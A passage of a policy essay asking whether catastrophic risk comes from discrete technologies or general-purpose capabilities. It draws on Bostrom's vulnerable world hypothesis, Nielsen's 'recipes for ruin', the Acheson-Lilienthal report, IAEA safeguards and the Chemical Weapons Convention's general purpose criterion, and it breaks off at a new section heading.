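# Does catastrophic danger lie in general-purpose capabilities or in particular technologies?

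## The argument and the terms it uses

A narrow enforcer is a hypothetical global authority whose only power is to prevent catastrophes. States would still handle taxes, schools, borders and ordinary crime, much as they do now. The idea attracts people who worry about engineered plagues or cheap weapons of mass destruction, because giving up a few technologies seems like a small loss of freedom for a lot of safety.

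That bargain only works if the dangerous technologies are few and easy to name. A *discrete technology* is a device, material or procedure that an official can recognise and list, such as a nerve agent or a uranium centrifuge. If catastrophe can only come from these, the enforcer needs a list and some inspectors. But the danger may come instead from *enabling capabilities*, which are general-purpose capacities, such as computing or DNA synthesis, that make many other things easier, including harmful ones. The same capacity then helps both a poisoner and a hospital, and an authority determined to remove the danger would have to reach into most of science and industry, even though its purpose was narrow.

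Three better-known ideas resemble the enforcer. *What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", strong enough to suppress any threat to its own supremacy. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested an "AI Nanny" in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) and developed the idea in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). It would be a mildly superhuman machine with powers of surveillance that would prevent the arrival of far more intelligent machines, either permanently or until people understood how to handle them. Around 2001, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would run beneath the physical world roughly as an operating system runs beneath a computer's programs, and would block any action by which one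 person harmed another against their will.

None of these is narrow by definition, and the Nanny's narrow brief could easily widen. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* proposes giving it a duty to yield control to another AI at a set time, but also a power to prevent any technological development that would hinder the Nanny. The limits of that power are unclear, since much ordinary progress in computing might hinder a machine overseer.

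### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

Bostrom (2019) makes the fullest case for such an authority in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than particular care.

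The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation gets far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition", Bostrom's name for the present state of the world. This condition has three features. States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And human motives vary, so among billions of people a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. "Devastation" means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts longer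 than a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks the evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He uses "technology" very broadly, to include scientific ideas, procedures and institutional designs. This makes a list of dangerous technologies harder to enforce, because an inspector can seize a centrifuge more easily than an idea.

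Bostrom sorts the ways a civilisation could be vulnerable into four types. Three involve powerful actors with a reason to use destructive force, many people who each do slight damage, or accidents. Type-1 bears most directly on the enforcer's list. It exists where some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this quite counts as a Type-1 vulnerability. If the same team could instead produce in a year a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release, he expects that civilisation would last only a few years.

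Bostrom's main illustration is an altered history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed to read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom changes only this fact, and asks what a government could do if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass.

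Secrecy fails early, because Szilard can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. A ban on nuclear physics would mean closing university departments and forcing out staff and students, who would try to guess the reason for the ban, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would discover the secret for themselves. The state could instead try to control the ingredients. It couldn't ban metal, because civilisation depends on it. It could outlaw glass and confiscate window panes, but shards would lie about the landscape for years, and some people would hide their batteries before the police came. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, Bostrom imagines many ruined cities, executions on the spot for possession, paid informants, frequent raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring.

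A list of banned weapons contributes little here. The authorities can outlaw the bomb on the first day, but the ban has no effect because everything that goes into the bomb has many innocent uses. In Bostrom's view, how well material controls work depends on how common the materials are. He calls restricting access to materials, instruments and infrastructure "a great way to mitigate some kinds" of threat, but says it fails where the ingredients "are needed in too many places in the economy", or where people everywhere already have them by the time someone discovers the dangerous idea.

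For limited sets of dangers he does recommend targeted measures, most of them in biology. Governments could require background checks and monitoring of staff in certain laboratories, license amateur biologists, track key materials and equipment, and restrict whom suppliers may sell to. He would also replace DNA synthesis machines that anyone can buy with a service run by a few closely monitored firms. These measures could matter most in the first years after a discovery, when the technique still requires special equipment and trained people, because screening the few who can use it would gain time. But he warns that the protection covers "only special subsets of scenarios" and might be temporary.

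He thinks general protection would require two things the world lacks. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone from carrying out a highly illegal act, and the other is global governance good enough to hold states to agreements on the gravest matters. Both could be limited in scope. The police would need to suppress only what nearly everyone strongly condemns, and the global institution would not need to make states cooperate on many other issues. But the policing he pictures would have everyone wear a camera and microphone around the neck, which he estimates would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Such a regime might prohibit very little, but it would monitor everyone all day.

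### Recipes for ruin

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who co-wrote a standard textbook on quantum computing, developed a similar worry largely before he read Bostrom, as he explains in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He calls the danger a "recipe for ruin", which he describes in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (2023) as a simple, easily implementable but catastrophic technology. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) defines it more fully as a simple, inexpensive recipe that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow, and that would do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nielsen knows of no such recipe today, but he expects that someone will eventually find one if discovery continues under present institutions.

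What counts as a recipe for ruin depends partly on its surroundings, so it changes over time. A pathogen that would devastate one population may barely affect another that has immunity, and a missile is less dangerous if an effective shield already exists. Nielsen also argues that one should ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem without putting the species at risk. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten everyone, but only by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks that bioengineering has now put world-changing destruction within plausible reach of smaller actors, at much lower cost.

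Nielsen's most distinctive claim is that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use". *Dual use* means usable for both peaceful and harmful ends. The claim comes from *Which Future?* (2026), the text of a talk he gave that January at the Astera Institute, where he works. He reasons that biology helps medicine by teaching us to control such things as immune evasion, the rate of lethal side effects and the rate at which a virus spreads. Someone who can change one of these for the better can very often change it for the worse. The understanding itself is neither good nor bad, and no one can acquire only the beneficial part.

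Nielsen's example is Evo 2, an Arc Institute model trained on roughly 128,000 genomes. As a safety measure, the developers left out of the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans. This worked in a limited sense, since the model performs very badly when asked for viruses that infect people. But the developers released the model and its training code openly, and he thinks further training would almost certainly undo the exclusion. Legitimate firms have good reason to want this, because gene therapy needs viruses that can enter human cells and escape the immune system. The exclusion was in effect a list of forbidden viruses, and it did not cover the general ability to model genomes, which was what mattered.

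Nielsen concedes in a footnote that the dial is only a heuristic. It fits nuclear weapons badly, for instance, because they depend on a chain reaction, which is a sudden change in kind rather than a gradual increase. He falls back on the claim that deep understanding is upstream of all applications, and that whether it does more good than harm is an empirical question about our particular universe.

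Even if knowledge is dual-use, control doesn't have to target the knowledge itself, as his own favourite example shows. Quantum mechanics helped to produce modern materials science, semiconductors and much of molecular biology, and it also underpins nuclear weapons. Yet governments didn't have to restrict quantum mechanics to limit who has the bomb. The knowledge spread, and they relied largely on controlling fissile material. Control can work at a later stage, where the harmful use needs something that the useful ones don't.

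### The objection as a numbered argument

Put together, the material from Bostrom and Nielsen yields an argument against the narrow enforcer:

1. To cause a catastrophe, a person or small group must complete several steps, such as learning a method, obtaining materials, making the harmful thing and using it.
2. General-purpose capacities make many of these steps easier at once.
3. No one of these capacities is a weapon.
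4. So a list of weapons misses much of the danger.
5. So the enforcer must classify the capacities themselves, which means deciding which of them are dangerous and restricting them.

Step 5 is the disputed one. The earlier steps aren't beyond question either.

In November 2018 the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology had been making small groups more destructive. In his Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he complained that nobody had shown a data series with such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He also cited Anders Sandberg, who had looked at an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar it puts the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons about level, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. If step 2 were already having its effect,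 one might expect to see it in figures like these. The objection is fair, but it predates the AI systems and biological design tools that Nielsen has in mind, and a record of past attacks is weak evidence about a capability that became cheap only recently. Nielsen offers historical comparison and judgement rather than the data series Hanson wants, so step 2 has to be defended separately for each technology.

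Step 3 has a precedent in a 1955 essay by John von Neumann, which Nielsen quotes at length. Von Neumann held that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Taken literally, this would mean that no list of dangerous technologies could work. That is too strong a generalisation, because a particular substance can sometimes be controlled even when the knowledge behind it can't be divided into useful and harmful parts. Von Neumann's main worries at the time, nuclear weapons and control of the climate, also differ in how far their useful and harmful sides can be separated.

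If steps 1 to 4 are all true, the enforcer needs something besides a list of weapons, but restricting general capacities is only one option. The enforcer could instead control a scarce ingredient that every route to the harm requires. It could forbid a purpose without restricting the equipment, as the law does when it punishes forgery but permits printing. Or it could let everyone use the general capacity and monitor how they use it. These alternatives may fail in a given case, but anyone defending step 5 has to show that they do.

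The last alternative requires a distinction that the phrase "how far the enforcer reaches" tends to blur. An enforcer's *scope of prohibition* is the set of activities it forbids, and its *scope of monitoring* is the set of activities it must observe to know that people are obeying. The two can differ greatly, as when a customs service forbids a dozen kinds of goods but claims the right to open every suitcase. Bostrom's cameras are the extreme case, with few prohibitions and total monitoring, while the ban on physics teaching in his story of the easy bomb is a very wide prohibition. Someone who says that an enforcer would have to "control" computing could mean either prohibiting or monitoring, and the harms to a free society are quite different.

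Nielsen asked whether anyone could design what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". Such a system would come with very strong guarantees, some of them mathematical, that it would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while preserving privacy, ordinary liberties and the freedom to develop most science and technology. He gives no design, and he grants that surveillance systems from the Stasi onwards have a horrendous record. In the terms above, he wants a wide scope of monitoring so that the scope of prohibition can stay narrow.

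According to Bostrom, how much monitoring with a wide scope can detect depends on how long a destructive use takes to prepare, how observable the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. Destructive uses of an enabling capability are often hard to tell apart from legitimate ones, because two people who run the same software on the same machine look the same from outside, whatever each of them intends.

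Step 5 looks hard to resist in one sort of case. Nielsen considers "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely difficult to defend against in any environment. His deliberately fanciful example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the surface of the Earth. The only protection, he says, would probably be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. If such a recipe exists and needs nothing scarce, the enforcer's prohibitions would have to extend to research itself.

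### Five steps and a bottleneck

The following example uses invented numbers to help show why general capacities worry people and why one well-guarded step can matter so much. It assumes that the steps are independent, so success at one does not change the probability of success at another.

Suppose a harmful project has five steps, each with a 0.2 chance of success. The chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, about one in three thousand. A specialised tool that raises one step to 0.8 makes the whole project four times as likely to succeed. A general capacity that raises four of the steps to 0.8 makes it 256 times as likely to succeed, because the fourfold gains multiply (4 × 4 × 4 × 4). The chance of completing the project rises to 0.082, or about one in twelve.

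| Case | Steps one to four, each | Step five | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.00032 |
| General capacity helps with four steps | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.082 |
| Same, with step five guarded | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Same, but step five has a substitute | 0.8 | 0.01, or 0.2 by another route | 0.085 |

If the enforcer can hold the chance of passing the fifth step down to 0.01, the total falls to 0.004, a twentieth of what it was, without any change in the general capacity. But if a different method of doing the fifth step appears, with its own 0.2 chance of working, someone who tries both methods gets past that step with a chance of 0.208. The total then goes back up to 0.085, and the protection is gone even though the original method is guarded as strictly as before. Even a substitute that works only one time in twenty would make the project about six times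 as likely to succeed as it was with the guard alone.

A *bottleneck* is a step towards a harmful result that nobody can skip or replace and that depends on something scarce. In the example, the fifth step stops being a bottleneck when the substitute appears. If the ingredient it depends on were common, no one could have held the step at 0.01.

This result depends partly on the assumption that the steps are independent. In practice one trait, such as the competence of the group, may determine success at several steps. In the extreme case, any group able to manage one of the original steps can manage them all. The chance of completing the project is then 0.2 from the start, and raising four steps to 0.8 changes nothing, because the fifth still stops the same groups as before. The same general capacity could therefore multiply the danger by 256 or leave it unchanged, depending on how the steps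 are related. A bottleneck is less sensitive to this, because no group can complete the project more often than it completes the hardest step. If that step has a 0.01 chance of success, the whole project has at most a 0.01 chance, however the other steps are related.

The guard limits each attempt's chance of success but not the number of attempts. A thousand independent attempts, each with a 0.004 chance of success, would produce about four successes, compared with 82 without the guard. Whether four is tolerable depends on how much damage each success does, so Bostrom's trade-off between ease and destructiveness matters here again. A guard of that strength might be good enough against a weapon that ruins a district, but it would be close to worthless against a pathogen that could kill billions, unless very few people tried.

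The real bomb differs from Bostrom's imaginary one in having a bottleneck of this kind. Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. According to Nielsen, McPhee's book prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. Neither got further than a design because, Nielsen says, "the bottleneck is fissile material", which the nuclear states still control fairly well. Energy isn't what makes the bomb expensive, since by Nielsen's estimate the electricity equivalent to a kiloton of explosive yield would cost on the order of 50,000 dollars at wholesale prices.

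An enforcer that relies on a bottleneck therefore has to care about substitutes at least as much as about the weapon. Bostrom would discourage research into laser isotope separation, a technique for enriching uranium, because any method that makes weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller plant weakens a barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for this. This is a narrow prohibition on a discrete technology, but the enforcer can write it only if someone notices in time that the technique threatens the barrier.

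The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks this could be done systematically. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as a blind draw, and proposes instead a map of possible technologies, showing which depend on which and where the dangerous ones lie. He compares this to the knowledge of a car mechanic, who doesn't know every part's specification but understands roughly what each does and which tend to fail. The comparison makes the project look a little easier than it is, since cars are designed by people and mechanics have seen thousands of them break. Ćirković admits that critics may find the space of technologies too complex to map, but argues that the burden of proof is on them because many past declarations of impossibility turned out wrong. An enforcer looking for bottlenecks, however, needs to know only the routes to one particular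 harm and whether they all depend on something scarce, which is much less than the whole map.

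## Nuclear material, where a short list has worked

Nuclear weapons suit a narrow enforcer best because they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and have no easier substitute. Bostrom's "easy nukes" story imagines a world without this bottleneck.

The material for a nuclear weapon is hard to produce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep nuclear material to peaceful uses, gives the basic facts in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. The two are chemically almost identical, so raising the share of uranium-235, known as enrichment, takes specialised plant and a long time. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. A state makes it by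 irradiating uranium in a reactor and then separating the plutonium from the radioactive spent fuel.

A few other materials could be used, but they also depend on reactors. Uranium-233 is one, and it is made by irradiating thorium. Natural thorium can't sustain a chain reaction by itself, so in practice production has to start in a reactor that runs on uranium or plutonium. The IAEA also tracks separated neptunium and americium, which it has sometimes called "alternative nuclear materials", but these too come from material that has been through a reactor. Every practical route therefore begins with uranium and goes through an enrichment plant or a reactor.

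### How much is enough

The IAEA quantifies this bottleneck with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kilograms for plutonium or uranium-233. For highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 per cent or more), it is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. Below 20 per cent it rises to 75 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, because the material would still need enriching.

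George Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that these are planning figures for inspectors, though people often mistake them for the least material a bomb requires. They allow for losses in manufacture and help determine how often inspectors must visit a plant so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. The IAEA aims to detect such a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, as it reminded Iran in a July letter (IAEA 2025).

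The choice of figure depends partly on money. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the lower figure, which would be politically charged for an agency he considers arguably underfunded already.

The 20 per cent line is a convention too. At exactly 20 per cent, 125 kilograms of uranium make one significant quantity, but just below the line it takes about 375, though no property of the metal changes that abruptly. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, whose article prompted Moore's, has raised proliferation concerns about reactor fuel enriched to slightly less than 20 per cent. So there is room to argue about where to draw the list's lines, though there is little argument about which materials belong on it.

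### Sorting the dangerous from the safe

The first serious attempt to write such a list came within a year of Hiroshima. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a policy for the international control of atomic energy. The committee turned to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The consultants worked on the problem nearly full-time for more than seven weeks and visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The State Department published the result as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

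Lilienthal's board called one of its first chapters "The Problem Has Definable Boundaries", which it defined in terms of uranium. If every route to a bomb starts with uranium, an authority can concentrate on what people do with that element and its products, and leave the rest of physics and industry alone.

The board then divided up the work that does involve uranium. It called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of three problems, either as it stood or after "subtle alterations":

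1. getting the raw materials;
2. producing plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality and in suitable quantity;
3. using these to make weapons.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report classed an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of the major problems of making a bomb. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, although a miner is a very long way from having a bomb. Small amounts of material, and plants that produced only small amounts, did not count. An activity was safe if, with minimal supervision, it was physically incapable of contributing to a weapon, whatever its operators intended. This made the scheme attractive because officials could apply it without judging anyone's intentions.

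A new Atomic Development Authority would have a monopoly on the dangerous activities: prospecting for, mining and refining uranium (and, to a lesser extent, thorium), enrichment, running the reactors and separation plants that make plutonium, and research into atomic explosives. Nations and private firms could freely use radioactive tracers in medicine and science. They could also run small research reactors and, with some supervision, large power reactors, provided that the fuel was unsuitable for bombs. The board estimated that turning diverted fuel from one such power reactor into a small number of weapons might take two or three years.

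This authority would have had a narrow subject but a large operation. Safe reactors needed fuel that only dangerous plants could make, and making it would generate electricity as a by-product. The board estimated that each kilowatt from safe reactors would require about one kilowatt from dangerous plants, so an international monopoly would have produced roughly half of the world's atomic power.

The board considered giving the authority a complete monopoly and rejected the idea. It thought a monopoly would be "hard to live under", and that the scheme might eventually lose support because people resented it. It also thought that scientists working freely outside the authority would keep the authority's experts in touch with the field and help to prevent "bureaucratic inbreeding". An enforcer that absorbs a whole science may become worse at understanding it, which is an argument for a narrow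 scope that doesn't depend on liberty.

But the board did not believe that a list enforced only by inspectors would work. It judged the prospects "hopeless" if nations carried on the dangerous activities themselves, because inspecting rival national programmes would breed suspicion and deceit. It also wanted the authority's staff to do research, including research on explosives, so that they could recognise misuse. The board warned that the line between dangerous and safe activities "will not stay fixed", and thought that an agency unable to redraw it would not deserve confidence.

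No one tried the plan. It would have required the United States to give up its lead, as the consultants acknowledged, and the Soviet Union blocked a revised version, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations.

### The hope of denatured fuel

The safe power reactors depended on what the board called denaturing. This meant altering plutonium or uranium-235 so that it was no longer suited to explosives but still worked as fuel, much as manufacturers make industrial alcohol undrinkable. The board conceded that a state could remove the denaturant, though only with complex facilities and considerable skill, and that advances in weapons design might one day make the material usable in weapons without that step.

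The hope of denaturing nuclear material survived for uranium but mostly failed for plutonium. The modern 20 per cent line is in effect a denaturing rule, because uranium diluted with enough uranium-238 falls into the IAEA's "indirect use" category, meaning it needs further processing before it can go into a weapon. The IAEA treats plutonium as "direct use" material unless at least 80 per cent of it is plutonium-238, a far higher proportion than power reactors ordinarily produce. Plutonium mixed into reactor fuel counts as direct use, and so does the plutonium in spent fuel, although extracting it would take more time and effort.

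This affects the board's calculations, because part of the industry it proposed to open to competition would have run on denatured plutonium, and inspectors today do not recognise ordinary reactor plutonium as safe. Diluting uranium still offers protection, but only while enrichment is hard, because enrichment reverses the dilution.

### What inspectors check now

The system that emerged is close to the one Lilienthal's board had rejected. States run the dangerous plants and international inspectors check them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires its other members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. Madden (2026), who evaluates safeguards at the IAEA, describes them in *Viewpoint* as technical measures to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons.

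| Activity | The 1946 proposal | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | International monopoly | States and firms mine; the legal definition of nuclear material leaves out ore but includes ore concentrate |
| Enrichment and plutonium separation | International monopoly | States may do both; those without weapons must accept inspection |
| Power reactors | Open to all if they use denatured fuel, under light supervision | States and firms run them; the IAEA inspects those under safeguards |
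| Making weapons | No national programmes; the authority alone researches explosives | The NPT forbids it to members without weapons; nuclear-armed states continue |
| Radioactive tracers | Free | Free of nuclear safeguards in ordinary medical and scientific use |

The work is modest in scale for something that covers nearly every country. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the IAEA's annual statement for 2025, lists nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations in 190 states, or about two a year for each site. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite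 images. The IAEA's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* counted just over 1,300 sites and slightly more verifications for 2024, so the number of sites is growing but the number of checks is not. Madden quotes the head of the safeguards department, Massimo Aparo, saying that the operating environment is more "financially strained than ever before".

One reason the numbers stay manageable is that the rules weight material by how close it is to a weapon. The IAEA counts in "effective kilograms". For plutonium this is simply the weight. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so that

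effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × (enrichment)²

At 90 per cent enrichment, about 1.2 kilograms of uranium make one effective kilogram. At 5 per cent, typical of power-reactor fuel, it takes 400 kilograms, and for natural uranium a separate rule sets the figure at 10 tonnes. A site that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram counts as a "facility", and smaller users fall into a lighter category. Safeguards also place little burden on physics departments because the duty to declare nuclear research, which states accept under an additional protocol to their safeguards agreements, excludes theoretical and basic science, along with medical and agricultural uses of radioisotopes.

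The weakness is in what states do not declare. The IAEA drew conclusions about 179 states for 2025, but it could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of them. For another 95, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

Iran shows what happens when a government stops cooperating with inspectors. Global Issues' *Nuclear energy watchdog chief raises ‘serious’ safety concerns* (2025) reported in March that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons enriching uranium to 60 per cent, and that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. In June 2025 the head of the IAEA (2025) put the stockpile of highly enriched uranium at over 400 kilograms. If all of it was enriched to 60 per cent, it contained about 240 kilograms of uranium-235, or between nine and ten significant quantities. Military attacks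 that month struck several of Iran's nuclear plants. A year later the IAEA (2026) still had no access to the damaged sites and had lost track of the material Iran had declared there, although it aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month. In a reply quoted by the IAEA (2026), Iran's government called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under the threat of further attack.

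The list of things to watch was right in this case, and before the attacks the inspectors had a good idea of how much declared material Iran had. They had no power to stop Iran from accumulating it or to insist on staying. A narrow enforcer would not need a longer list, but it would need that power, which no state has granted the IAEA.

After eight decades, nine states have nuclear weapons, and no private group is known to have built one. Safeguards are not the only reason, since many states never wanted the bomb and others rely on an ally that has it. The bottleneck also failed to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. It works much better against small groups, which can't build a reactor or an enrichment plant, than against a determined government. That suits an enforcer worried mainly about Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

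### Smaller plants and ordinary parts

In 1946 Lilienthal's board listed enrichment "by any methods now known to us" as dangerous. Those methods required plants on the scale of Oak Ridge. Gas centrifuges, which later replaced them, need much smaller buildings and a small fraction of the electricity, so a centrifuge plant is easier to hide. Iran built one inside a mountain at Fordow, and Western governments exposed it in 2009, before it began operating.

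Centrifuges also make the list less clear-cut, because many of their parts resemble things that other industries buy. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and a network he ran later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2003, authorities intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. The Malaysian engineering firm that had made them said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. That was plausible, whether or not it was true, and officials who want to control such parts have to look into ordinary machine shops.

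Governments have responded by adding equipment to the list, but with qualifications that keep it from covering whole industries. Under the additional protocol, states report exports of equipment designed or prepared for nuclear use. They also report exports of graphite above a set purity and density, but only if it is for a reactor and one country receives more than 30 tonnes of it in a year. Other graphite, such as the kind in pencils, is exempt. The IAEA's governing board has likewise asked for reports on Iran's centrifuges as well as its uranium. So far, smaller plants have expanded monitoring much more than prohibition.

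Laser enrichment, which uses light to distinguish one isotope from another, could take this further, and it is the technique whose development Bostrom would discourage. In 2004 South Korea disclosed to the IAEA that some of its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in a laboratory in 2000 without declaring it. The amount was far too small for a weapon, but inspectors visited the country regularly and still learned of the experiment from the government. No one has yet shown that lasers would let a small group produce bomb material, and turning a laboratory result into a working plant has proved slow even for well-funded companies.

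If someone did make enrichment cheap and compact, the enforcer could fall back on controlling uranium itself, the first item on the 1946 list, but this would be a much weaker safeguard. One significant quantity of natural uranium is 10 tonnes, and the world's mines produce tens of thousands of tonnes a year. If the total were 50,000, inspectors would have to notice the loss of one part in five thousand across every mine and mill. They would also have to look for secret mining, since uranium is not a rare element. The alternative would be to police the lasers and the laboratories that use them. The list of nuclear dangers is short because only one practical starting material occurs in nature and it is hard to refine, though engineers have been making it easier to refine since 1946.

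## Chemical and biological weapons: banning by purpose

Chemical weapons have no essential ingredient equivalent to uranium. There are many ways to make a poison gas, and most start from chemicals that factories produce by the thousand tonnes. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make polyurethane foam and polycarbonate plastic. A treaty that banned phosgene outright would halt much of this production, but omitting it would leave a proven weapon legal.

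The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, avoids this choice by banning a purpose instead of a substance. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, applies almost the same rule to germs and toxins. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, so comparing the two gives an idea of what monitoring contributes, but only a rough one because germs are also harder to monitor than gases.

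### The general purpose criterion

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article II counts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only if "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes.

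The article then sets out the permitted purposes and forbids all others. States may use toxic chemicals for peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine, and for protection against chemical weapons. They may also use them for military purposes that don't depend on poisoning anyone (some rocket fuels are very toxic), and for law enforcement, including domestic riot control. Under this rule, which lawyers call the *general purpose criterion*, the treaty bans a substance according to why someone holds it, whether or not it is on a list.

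Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the words about types and quantities matter a great deal. Nitrogen mustard is a blister agent that doctors have also used against cancer. A few grams of it at a hospital have an obvious explanation, but ten tonnes at an army depot do not, whatever the commander says they are for.

The rule also covers substances that the treaty doesn't list, such as chlorine, which is used to disinfect drinking water. When Syrian forces dropped cylinders of chlorine on towns during the civil war, it was a chemical weapon under Article II, without any need to amend the treaty.

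In 1946 Lilienthal's board wanted the opposite kind of rule, which officials could apply to nuclear plants without judging anyone's motives. A rule about purposes inevitably leads to arguments about them. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and well over a hundred of the hostages died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, which the treaty permits. The treaty's members did not decide until 2021, by a majority of the votes cast, that using such drugs as aerosols was inconsistent with the law-enforcement exception. An enforcer with a purpose rule would need something like a court to settle such cases, and its members would have a good deal of power.

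### What the schedules are for

The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, set out what states must declare and what inspectors should look for, but they do not set the limits of the ban. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference on the Middle East, explains that the schedules sort chemicals mainly by how much legitimate use they have, since a substance with no peaceful use is the easiest to restrict.

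| Group | Criterion | Examples | When a state must declare a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or no peaceful use; developed or used mainly as a weapon | Sarin, VX, sulphur mustard | Above 100 grams a year for research or medicine; no state may hold more than 1 tonne in all |
| Schedule 2 | Some legitimate uses; not made in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | Above 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
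| Schedule 3 | Significant legitimate uses; made in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Above 30 tonnes a year |
| On no schedule | Most organic chemicals | Many pesticides, dyes and drug ingredients | Above 200 tonnes a year for the site, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

Some entries name a single substance and others a whole chemical family, so the lists cover more chemicals than they have entries. The *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's National Authority CWC counts 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states had declared by the end of 2023.

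Few countries do the most sensitive work. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 24 states had declared planned activities at Schedule 1 facilities for 2026. If the treaty monitored only these facilities, it would have something close to the short list and small inspectorate that advocates of a narrow enforcer have in mind.

### Inspecting plants that make nothing on the list

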